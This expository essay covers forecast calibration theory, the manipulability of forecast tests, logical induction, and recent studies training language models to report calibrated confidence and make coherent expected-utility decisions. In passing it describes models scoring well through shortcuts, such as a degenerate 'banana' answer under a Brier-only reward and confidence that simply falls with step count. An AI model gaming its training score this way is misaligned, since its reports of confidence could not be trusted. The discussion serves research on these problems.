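A forecaster who says 0.5 every day is calibrated only where it rains half the time. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather but may randomize can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days. Their randomized rule uses only past forecasts and outcomes. For every sequence and every ε > 0, the probability that its calibration error is below ε eventually exceeds 1 − ε.

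The sequence may even come from an adversary who chooses each day's weather to make the forecaster fail the test. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except the outcome of the randomization.

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain if the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast then differs by at least 0.5 from the frequency of rain on the days it is given, so the squared calibration error never falls below 0.25.

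An example shows how randomizing helps. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 0.1 and records a surplus for each, the number of wet days minus the number the forecasts implied. After 100 days at 0.4, of which 46 were wet, the surplus for 0.4 is +6. After 100 days at 0.5, of which 47 were wet, the surplus for 0.5 is −3. So 0.4 has been too low and 0.5 too high. The forecaster now says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, giving the smaller chance to the value whose surplus is further from zero.

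Rain would make the record worse if the forecast were 0.4 and better if it were 0.5. A dry day would do the reverse. With these odds the two effects almost cancel, and the expected sum of the squared surpluses rises by about 0.7 if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't. If the forecaster had simply said 0.4, rain would have raised the sum by 7.6. There is always either a value with no surplus or a neighbouring pair like this one, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low. The adversary can therefore never raise the expected sum by much in a day, and the surpluses stay small relative to the number of days. How small depends on the spacing of the permitted forecasts.

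Foster and Vohra (2011) give a more abstract proof in *Calibration*, a survey of the field. They treat forecasting as a game in which the adversary gains whatever the forecaster loses. If the adversary had to announce a plan first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain from the plan and round it to the nearest permitted value, keeping the calibration error small. By the minimax theorem, if both sides may randomize in a finite game of this kind, knowing the opponent's random plan in advance gives no advantage, so some randomized strategy must do equally well without seeing the plan.

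This forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A network with fixed weights gets no such feedback, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stay calibrated when the weather changes. Even a long calibrated record isn't proof that the network understands the subject, because a forecaster that knows nothing about the subject can produce a calibrated record of any length.

### Stricter tests

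An examiner could respond by testing more than calibration. In one of the survey's examples, two dry days are followed by two wet days, and the pattern repeats forever. A forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, although rain is certain after two dry days. The examiner could add checks for the days that follow two dry ones and for other patterns. But in 2003 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out. Foster and Vohra point out that although such a forecaster's forecasts will eventually fit the past record, they are not guaranteed to fit what comes next.

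Alvaro Sandroni went further the same year and considered every test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes anyone who announces the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows how the test works but nothing about the weather can also pass it with probability 1 − ε, whatever the weather does. The proof again treats forecasting as a game against an adversary. Any random plan the adversary adopts is a probability distribution over sequences, so a forecaster who knew the plan could announce those probabilities, and the test would have to pass it. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a strategy that works without knowing the plan.

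*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that ignorant forecasters can pass even when the examiner has an unlimited record, provided that any rejection depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. In the paper's simplest example, the examiner compares the average forecast with the share of wet days. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0, and forecasts 1 when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive and 0.5 when it is zero. After the first day the total is always +0.5 or −0.5, so after 1,000 days the two averages differ by 0.0005.

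There are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but they require the forecaster to supply a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for histories that never happen. A trained network meets this requirement because an inspector can run it on any invented history, whereas a human expert who publishes one forecast a day does not. But the known tests are unusable in practice. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) observes that some have no bound on the number of steps they take, and others rely on the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis.

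### Rivals, priors and computing power

Sandroni's result depends on requiring the test to pass a forecaster who knows the true process, whatever that process is. Stewart relaxes this requirement and shows that testing generally works if a true expert may fail with small probability, judged by the examiner's prior beliefs about the process. This is a reasonable concession because most examiners have some idea of how weather behaves, but the verdict then depends partly on that idea being sound.

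A tester without such a prior can instead compare the forecaster with a rival. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which, to any desired precision and in a fixed, finite time. The test resembles a comparison of likelihoods, where each expert's likelihood is the product of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster says 0.9 or 0.1 each day and the other always says 0.5. If the first leans the right way on 18 of 20 days, the ratio of their likelihoods is 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,600 to 1 in favor of the first.

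In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose checking whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. The forecaster who always says 0.5 fails this test because it rains on nine in ten of the days when the rival says 0.9.

These comparisons can show that a forecaster is worse than a better-informed rival, but someone training a network often has no such rival to compare it with. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that proper scoring rules are good for ranking two forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster against an unknown process, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the process is. A Brier score of 0.09 might be the best possible, or a meteorologist with a barometer might get 0.02.

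Fortnow and Vohra reply that Sandroni's ignorant forecaster can do unlimited calculation, and they designed a test that exploits this. The test treats the wet and dry days as binary digits that spell out a number and then its prime factors, such as 8,633 followed by 97 and 89. A forecaster fails if the correct factors come up after it gave them a probability below ε, conditional on the number. Someone who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, because factors with a true probability below ε come up less than a fraction ε of the time. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least ε, and anyone could then use its forecasts to factor numbers. Fortnow and Vohra think it unlikely that an efficient method for factoring exists. A more elaborate version of the test would require the forecaster to solve even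 harder problems.

This limits Sandroni's theorem considerably, since real forecasters and networks have bounded computing power. But it does little to make a plain calibration test harder to pass, because the ledger forecaster needs only eleven running totals, one for each permitted forecast, and a source of random numbers.

### Prices for mathematical claims

The factors of a number follow from the number itself, so the factoring test already involves logical uncertainty. MIRI's standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty is the logical induction criterion, which is much more demanding than calibration. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% is an offer to buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

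The reasoner publishes a list of prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. A trader's holdings on a given day have a possible value for each way of assigning truth and falsehood to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some power of n.

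*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that a trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. No trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling as a price crosses 50 cents, which was the adversary's trick against a forecaster who couldn't randomize. Prices can therefore meet this criterion without randomization, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices for any theorem prover.

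The criterion rules out some of the ignorance that calibration misses. If true and false claims alternate in a list and the reasoner prices them all at 50 cents, a trader can keep making money by buying only the true ones. The criterion also makes the price of each sentence converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, never risking more than 40 cents on a share. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they equal $1 only for sentences that the theorem prover eventually proves.

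If no fast method predicts the late digits of pi, the reasoner's price on day n for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows. If the reasoner kept the price at 15 cents, a trader could sell these shares, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and make an average of 5 cents on each. A one-line program that answers 10% to every question about a digit would give almost the same prices for late digits without doing any arithmetic, though it would differ on digits that the reasoner has had time to compute.

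No finite list of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. A market that meets it would still do so if the prices of the first million days were replaced with nonsense, such as $1 for "1 + 1 = 3". If some trader could exploit the altered market, another trader could exploit the original by sitting out the first million days and then placing the same orders, with the nonsense prices written into its program in case the orders depend on them. The value of the two traders' holdings would differ by only a bounded amount, because orders on any one day are bounded in size. But no trader can exploit the original market, so none can exploit the altered one. Conversely, a reasoner that copied a million days of excellent prices and published nonsense ever after would fail the criterion.

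Long-run calibration technically has the same loophole, since a million bad forecasts make no difference to a limit, but it has usable convergence rates. Gupta and Ramdas report randomized strategies whose calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so an examiner has some idea of how much error to expect after 10,000 forecasts. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues admit to "poor convergence bounds". Their criterion rules out pricing both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at $1, for program after program, until each program finishes, because a trader could sell both shares for $2 and never owe more than $1. The prices must improve eventually, but the criterion doesn't specify when.

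A training score uses finitely many prices, so it has to measure something other than the criterion, such as the log score on sentences whose truth is already known. Even an algorithm that provably meets the criterion need not reason in a way that people can follow. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's mechanism for updating its beliefs is "not very transparent".

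### Practice on questions with known answers

Arbital's proposal to train a learner on logical sentences had the drawback that only fairly simple sentences can serve as training examples. In 2019, agent foundations researchers Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy discussed whether practice on computable questions would teach an agent to reason about harder ones.

Demski began by comparing logic to prediction. An agent that seeks reward benefits from also learning to predict its surroundings, because it gets so much feedback on its predictions. Demski thought logic might help in a similar way. By trying out ways of reasoning on programs it can run, an agent would learn to judge programs that take too long to run, and some of those judgments would be useful in the outside world. For instance, once it understood the rules of chess, it should be able to find good strategies by thinking, without a designer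 having to arrange many games for it.

Kosoy saw merit in this but doubted that it required formal logic. In Kosoy's version, a learning agent has access to a computer that will run any program for a limited time. Suppose the agent's best hypothesis about its environment includes a program that runs too slowly for the agent to act on its results, and that a much longer program computes the same function quickly. The agent would need a huge amount of experience to learn the longer program from observation alone. But in its free time, it can run programs on the computer and learn that the two are equivalent. It can then use the quick one from then on.

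Practice could plausibly help in that way, but the agent can directly compare the two programs only on inputs for which the slow one finishes. Suppose the question is whether n² + n + 41 is prime. The answer is yes for every n from 0 to 39, so a learner that practised on those forty cases could replace a slow test for primes with the rule "always yes" and get a perfect log score. The rule fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41². More practice would expose this failure, but other patterns may fail only at numbers too large for anyone to check. Kosoy hoped to prove that an agent can learn such mathematical hypotheses given enough examples relative to their complexity, but had not yet worked out the details. Such a proof would still need some assumption connecting the examples to the hard cases.

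Kosoy and Demski also disagreed about where to look for a theory of intelligence. Kosoy preferred to ask which criteria an algorithm satisfies, arguing that people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. Demski also wanted criteria, but ones that capture things people evidently do, such as estimating how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true. Logical induction had improved Demski's understanding of such estimates, but Demski conceded that it is far too slow to be how people make them, "so there is still something left to understand".

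## What language models learn when trained on calibration and expected utility

A language model can write a probability after its answer, and researchers can score that probability with a proper scoring rule and train the model on the score. They can also describe a decision, state how good or bad each outcome would be, and train the model to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Both kinds of training work well on cases similar to the training examples, but only part of the improvement carries over when the subject or wording changes.

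### A reward for honest confidence

Models usually learn to solve problems with checkable answers through reinforcement learning. The training program samples several responses to each question, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The standard score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence q as well, and used the reward

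R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The Brier term alone would not achieve this. A model that answered "banana" to every question with a confidence of 0 would have a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues point out that the log score has a similar problem even with the correctness term added. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported with a confidence of 0.6, has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while "banana" with a confidence of 0 gets 0. With the Brier term instead of the log score, the expected reward for the honest answer is 0.36, and "banana" still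 gets 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

The table gives two measures. Expected calibration error sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between each band's mean confidence and its share of correct answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so uninformative confidences score 0.5.

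| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%). Off-distribution, calibration error was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, while AUROC hardly changed. In Foster and Hart's terms, the model's sorting of its answers carried over better than the probabilities it gave them. However, the averages combine very different question sets, and the pattern was less clear when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead. In that case, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 off-distribution, and calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

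The low calibration error on HotpotQA is also less impressive than it looks. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.62 would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with the trained model's 0.21.

The model's confidences also became inconsistent with one another off-distribution. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and summed the averages. At most one answer can be correct, so the sum should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on other questions, though by less than after training on correctness alone. No term in the reward compares rival answers, so the sums were probably near 1 on HotpotQA as a by-product of calibration, and rose where the model lost that calibration.

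The trained model's responses included a written analysis of its uncertainty, but most of the gain in calibration came from changes that the analysis does not show. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

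Some of the trouble off-distribution may come from asking for the wrong probability. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, which it can estimate before it starts reasoning, from the chance that the answer it has just given is correct, and trains a model to report both. If 5 of 8 sampled responses to a problem are correct, the target for the earlier estimate is 0.625 in all eight, while the target for the later one is 1 for each correct response and 0 for each incorrect one. This method had the lowest calibration error and Brier score of those compared on GPQA and TriviaQA, two question sets absent from training. Matching each estimate to its proper target helped most when the questions differed from those in training.

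A change in difficulty alone can upset calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used 1,024 labelled answers to calibrate a model that judges whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct, then used its judgments to train a smaller model. On problems that the smaller model mostly failed before training, the judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

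### Five scoring rules with the same optimum

Honest reports get the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, so in theory the choice of rule for training should not matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five different rules. The training set had 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether US inflation would reach 4% in a given month. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date, and the answers came from later events. The table shows results on 965 further questions.

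| Scoring rule | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

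For comparison, 28.5% of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have a Brier score of 0.204.

The rules have the same optimum but differ in how strongly they push a forecaster towards it. The training program compares each forecast's score with the average of eight forecasts sampled for the same question, so the gaps between scores drive the learning. If an event happens, the Brier rule scores a forecast of 0.10 higher than one of 0.02 by 0.15, and a forecast of 0.58 higher than one of 0.50 by 0.07. Under the log rule, the corresponding gaps are 1.61 and 0.15. The log rule pushes about eleven times as hard at the bottom of the scale as in the middle, while the Brier rule pushes only twice as hard. This difference might not matter with unlimited training, but these runs had 200 steps.

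Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, better use of information, and less random variation between forecasts. The Brier-trained and log-trained models had nearly the same Brier score, but the Brier-trained model gained most from better use of information, while much of the log-trained model's gain came from less random variation. Turtel and colleagues ran most of the rules only once, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance. But when they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, the two models still differed in where their gains came from.

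Scoring rules with the same ideal forecaster thus produced forecasters with measurably different outputs. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the differences could be larger on other kinds of questions.

### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent, meaning a model that acts in a series of steps, can forecast whether it will finish its own task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies an agent based on a 7-billion-weight model. At every step, the agent gives its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed, and training rewards it according to how the attempt turns out. The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out with typed commands.

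Training with four versions of the reward lowered calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this drop to the agents learning the base rate. Successful attempts accounted for 5.7% of steps, and training lowered the agents' average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Always forecasting 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so even the best was only slightly better than the constant forecast, and the worst matched it.

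The trained agents became better at separating successes from failures. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This could mean that the agent recognizes hard tasks, or that it notices when an attempt is going badly. To separate these explanations, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The untrained agent scored 0.61 on that comparison and the trained ones scored between 0.59 and 0.66, and none met the standard for improvement that Hathidara had set in advance. The gain came from telling tasks apart, and it was already visible at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. An agent could achieve this by learning, for example, that tasks involving two objects usually fail, without tracking its progress at all.

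The result was different in TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. Training improved the comparison between attempts at the same game by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over whole attempts.

In another experiment, on recorded attempts, Hathidara built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the response. It scored 0.79 in ALFWorld and 0.86 in TextWorld, while the trained agent's confidence scored 0.68 and 0.72. An agent could therefore take a shortcut and score well by lowering its confidence as the steps went by. After Hathidara statistically removed the influence of step number and length, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.63 and 0.68, compared with about 0.5 without training. Training had taught the agent more than this shortcut, but less than the original scores suggested.

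### Where a stated confidence comes from

A model could also take a shortcut when it rates its own answers. As it writes, it gives a probability to every possible next token, so its stated confidence might only reflect how probable the tokens of its answer were. That would measure how natural the answer sounded as text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mostly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They did not train it on calibration.

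A model of this kind processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. The activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In these experiments, the model's answer came first, then a line break, then a request for its confidence. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, the activations at the line break would contain no confidence signal, because the request had not yet appeared.

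The activations at the line break after the answer contained an assessment of confidence. Adding the pattern typical of confident answers there raised the confidence the model then stated, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. Making the same changes one token later had no effect. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. They also blocked information from reaching the token where the model is about to state its confidence. With a short prompt, cutting that token off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated confidences, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. The model apparently forms an assessment right after answering and retrieves it when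 asked for its confidence.

Six measures of token probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Their results rule out that this model merely repeats token probabilities, but they don't show what the evaluation consists of. It might depend partly on how familiar the topic is.

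Other parts of a network can distort such an assessment before the model states it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers that two models, each with about 3 billion weights, had given with high confidence. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, changed nothing else, and traced how the models' internal activity differed. They focused on cases where the correct answer made the model less confident. A small set of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the difference. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated about three quarters of the models' preference for high confidence over low.

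Adjusting ten of these components greatly improved calibration, but in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the adjustment with the lowest calibration error did not give the best forecasts. Zhao and colleagues replaced the components' activity with a fixed average, which lowered calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.57 to 0.018. A moderate adjustment lowered it only to 0.063 but had a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161 (lower is better). The answers were the same in both cases, so the fixed average probably improved calibration partly by making the confidences more alike.

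The training data can also teach a model a crude rule for stating its confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence that had taken ten samples to measure. Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of correct ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high. The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence at the top of the scale, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

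Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77, but the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 95% confidence were correct 77% of the time, and those given 5% were correct 22% of the time. This split reflects the training set, in which the ten samples were all correct or all wrong for 85% of the questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that was not in the training data, AUROC was only 0.62.

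The untrained model already contained better information about whether its answers were correct than it expressed. A simple classifier that read its activations could predict correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.84, while the confidence it stated in its text had an AUROC of 0.55. For this model, at least, training mainly had to connect the output to that information, and it did so only coarsely.

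### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's confidence could be accurate and still have no influence on what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence influences the choice between answering a question and abstaining. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then asked the questions again with an added option to decline. The earlier probability predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

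Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they pushed them towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that the activations affect the choice to abstain, but somewhat weaker evidence that they represent confidence. The researchers found the direction to push by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred that answer only slightly, so some of the effect could come from an inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for abstaining.

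The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention beyond what the option probabilities predicted, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore have no single number that serves as its belief.

In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The wording that worked for GPT-4o failed for Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Whether Gemma compared its confidence with the threshold therefore depended on the wording of the instruction.

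### Training models to act on their own beliefs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the complete procedure of forming a belief, weighing the penalties and choosing. They also systematically tested where the training generalized. Each decision has the same form as the pump controller's, with one penalty for acting needlessly and another for failing to act.

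The cases come from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. In one of them, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses. The model must give the probability that the student will drop out, and must decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability is at least 0.091, a threshold that isn't in the prompt.

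Yamin and colleagues used ten cases from each dataset and five pairs of costs, and described each decision in eight ways. These framings fall into four classes:

- paying for protection, as an intervention or as insurance
- offsetting a risk, with a bet or a trade
- choosing between a certain payment and one that depends on the event
- comparing abstract ratios of costs or rewards.

They ran six small models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with between 2 and 12 billion weights.

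For each case, they first asked the model for a probability five times, without mentioning a decision, and took the average as its belief. They then presented the same evidence with a decision attached and asked for both a probability and an action. This separates two errors that a count of wrong actions would combine. The model may change its probability merely because something is at stake, or it may choose an action that doesn't fit the probability it just gave.

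When the prompt asked only for a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of the untrained models' actions contradicted the probability in the same response. A coin flip would contradict it half the time. The larger models did little better than the smaller ones.

Yamin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Each answer contained the model's own earlier belief, stated as a probability, and the action that minimizes expected cost under that belief. Actual outcomes were not used, so the training aimed at coherence rather than accuracy. In the version they call direct, the answer contained only the probability and the action. In the other, it also contained written reasoning that ended with a calculation of expected costs. They kept five of the 20 datasets out of training entirely, along with two of the eight framings in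 each run. In half of the runs, those two framings made up a complete class.

Direct training reduced contradictions for every model, and the improvement carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unseen datasets was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. Error rates rose when the framing was new but a related one had appeared in training, and rose further when the whole class of framings was new. In that last case, the models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions, though this was better than before training.

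Training with written reasoning worked better on familiar framings, where the three strongest models went wrong less than 2% of the time. But those three models already did well without training if the prompt asked them to reason in writing, with error rates of 5% to 8%. On entirely new classes of framing, two of them, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, did worse after training than when merely prompted, as did the mid-sized Gemma model. A likely reason is that the calculations in the training targets followed a fixed template for each framing. A model could learn to fill in six templates and then force an unfamiliar payoff into one of them. (Whether written calculations reflect what a model computes is a matter for a later section.)

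Belief stability shows the reverse pattern. Before training, introducing a decision shifted the models' probabilities by 0.10 to 0.27 more than random variation between responses would explain. Direct training reduced this excess to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings added at most 0.02, but on new datasets the excess was two to three times as large as on familiar ones. Training with written reasoning was less reliable here, and for the largest Gemma and Qwen models it often did no better than a prompt that asked for reasoning.

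The two patterns make sense together if the model learned particular cases. The framing describes the costs, so a model that learned to handle particular descriptions of costs would choose badly when the description changed. The evidence varies with the subject, so a model that learned what probability to give for students with failed courses would keep that probability steady, but its probabilities would drift again when the subject was bank loans. A model that had learned the general rule "do not let the costs change the probability" should be about as steady on bank loans as on students.

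In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues tested how models respond to missing information. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the intervention takes. Expected costs then can't be compared, so the correct response is to give a probability, identify the missing cost and decline to choose. Under direct prompting, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Direct training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

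These models still chose wrongly in 12% to 27% of the cases with complete information, and four of the six had done better before training, when prompted to reason in writing. Yamin and colleagues got the best results by having one trained model check for missing costs and pass the complete cases to another, which made the decision. A model that calculates both expected costs should detect a missing cost, because it can't do the calculation without it. The two tasks interfered with each other within one model, which suggests that it learned them as separate skills.

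### What mismatches and transfer reveal

These were small models, and larger ones do better. According to Yamin and colleagues, earlier evaluations of leading models, including *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), found that the models make imperfect but fairly coherent decisions, though their actions still sometimes diverge from their stated beliefs.

A mismatch between a belief and an action can have several causes. Suppose a model faces the pump controller's decision at costs (2, 3), gives a 0.3 probability of a leak and shuts down the pump anyway, although the threshold is 0.4. It may have acted on a higher probability than the one it reported. It may instead have acted on 0.3 but treated a missed leak as costing at least 4.67, the level at which shutting down becomes the right choice, rather than 3. Or it may have misunderstood the question.

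*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) helps to separate these possibilities by giving a model the same decision in equivalent forms, using 500 cases in each subject area. One form tells the model to act if the probability is above 33%, another specifies that a missed event is twice as costly as a false alarm, and a third offers a bet at odds of 2 to 1. An expected-utility maximizer would treat all three alike. The explicit threshold involves no costs, so distorted costs cannot explain a mismatch there. If the model applies the threshold correctly but gets the bet wrong, the error is in how it handles the payoffs.

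The models in Yamin and colleagues' experiment did well on new subjects, using datasets that were not in their training, so they could not have simply stored the right action for each case. They must have learned something more general, but it need not be a comparison of expected costs, because the five cost ratios were the same in training and testing. A model that had memorized the probability threshold for each ratio would make the same choices as one that compares expected costs, on every subject and in every framing whose payoffs it could read. Even the pump controller's shortcut of avoiding the more costly error gives the right action at all five ratios whenever the probability is between 1/6 and 5/6. Testing a new ratio, such as 2 to 3, would expose both shortcuts.

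High error rates are just as hard to interpret. A model that makes the wrong decision 43% of the time in an unfamiliar framing may have no general way to compare costs, or it may have one but apply it to the wrong numbers, because it uses the price of a bet as the loss from a missed event. Having the model list both costs before deciding would help distinguish these explanations, provided it then uses the costs it listed. Yamin and colleagues measured only outputs, whereas the interventions on Gemma's activations altered a confidence signal inside the network and changed what the model did. A comparable experiment on expected utility would have to find where a trained network represents a cost, change that representation, and check whether the action changes at the threshold the new cost implies.

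## Training on problems where decision theories disagree

The dispute over how two identical programs should play a prisoner's dilemma is about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. Yamin and colleagues did not train their models on problems that raise this dispute, since the leading theories agree about decisions such as whether to offer a struggling student support. The standard case in which the theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

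### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

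Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the action. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so it has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box.

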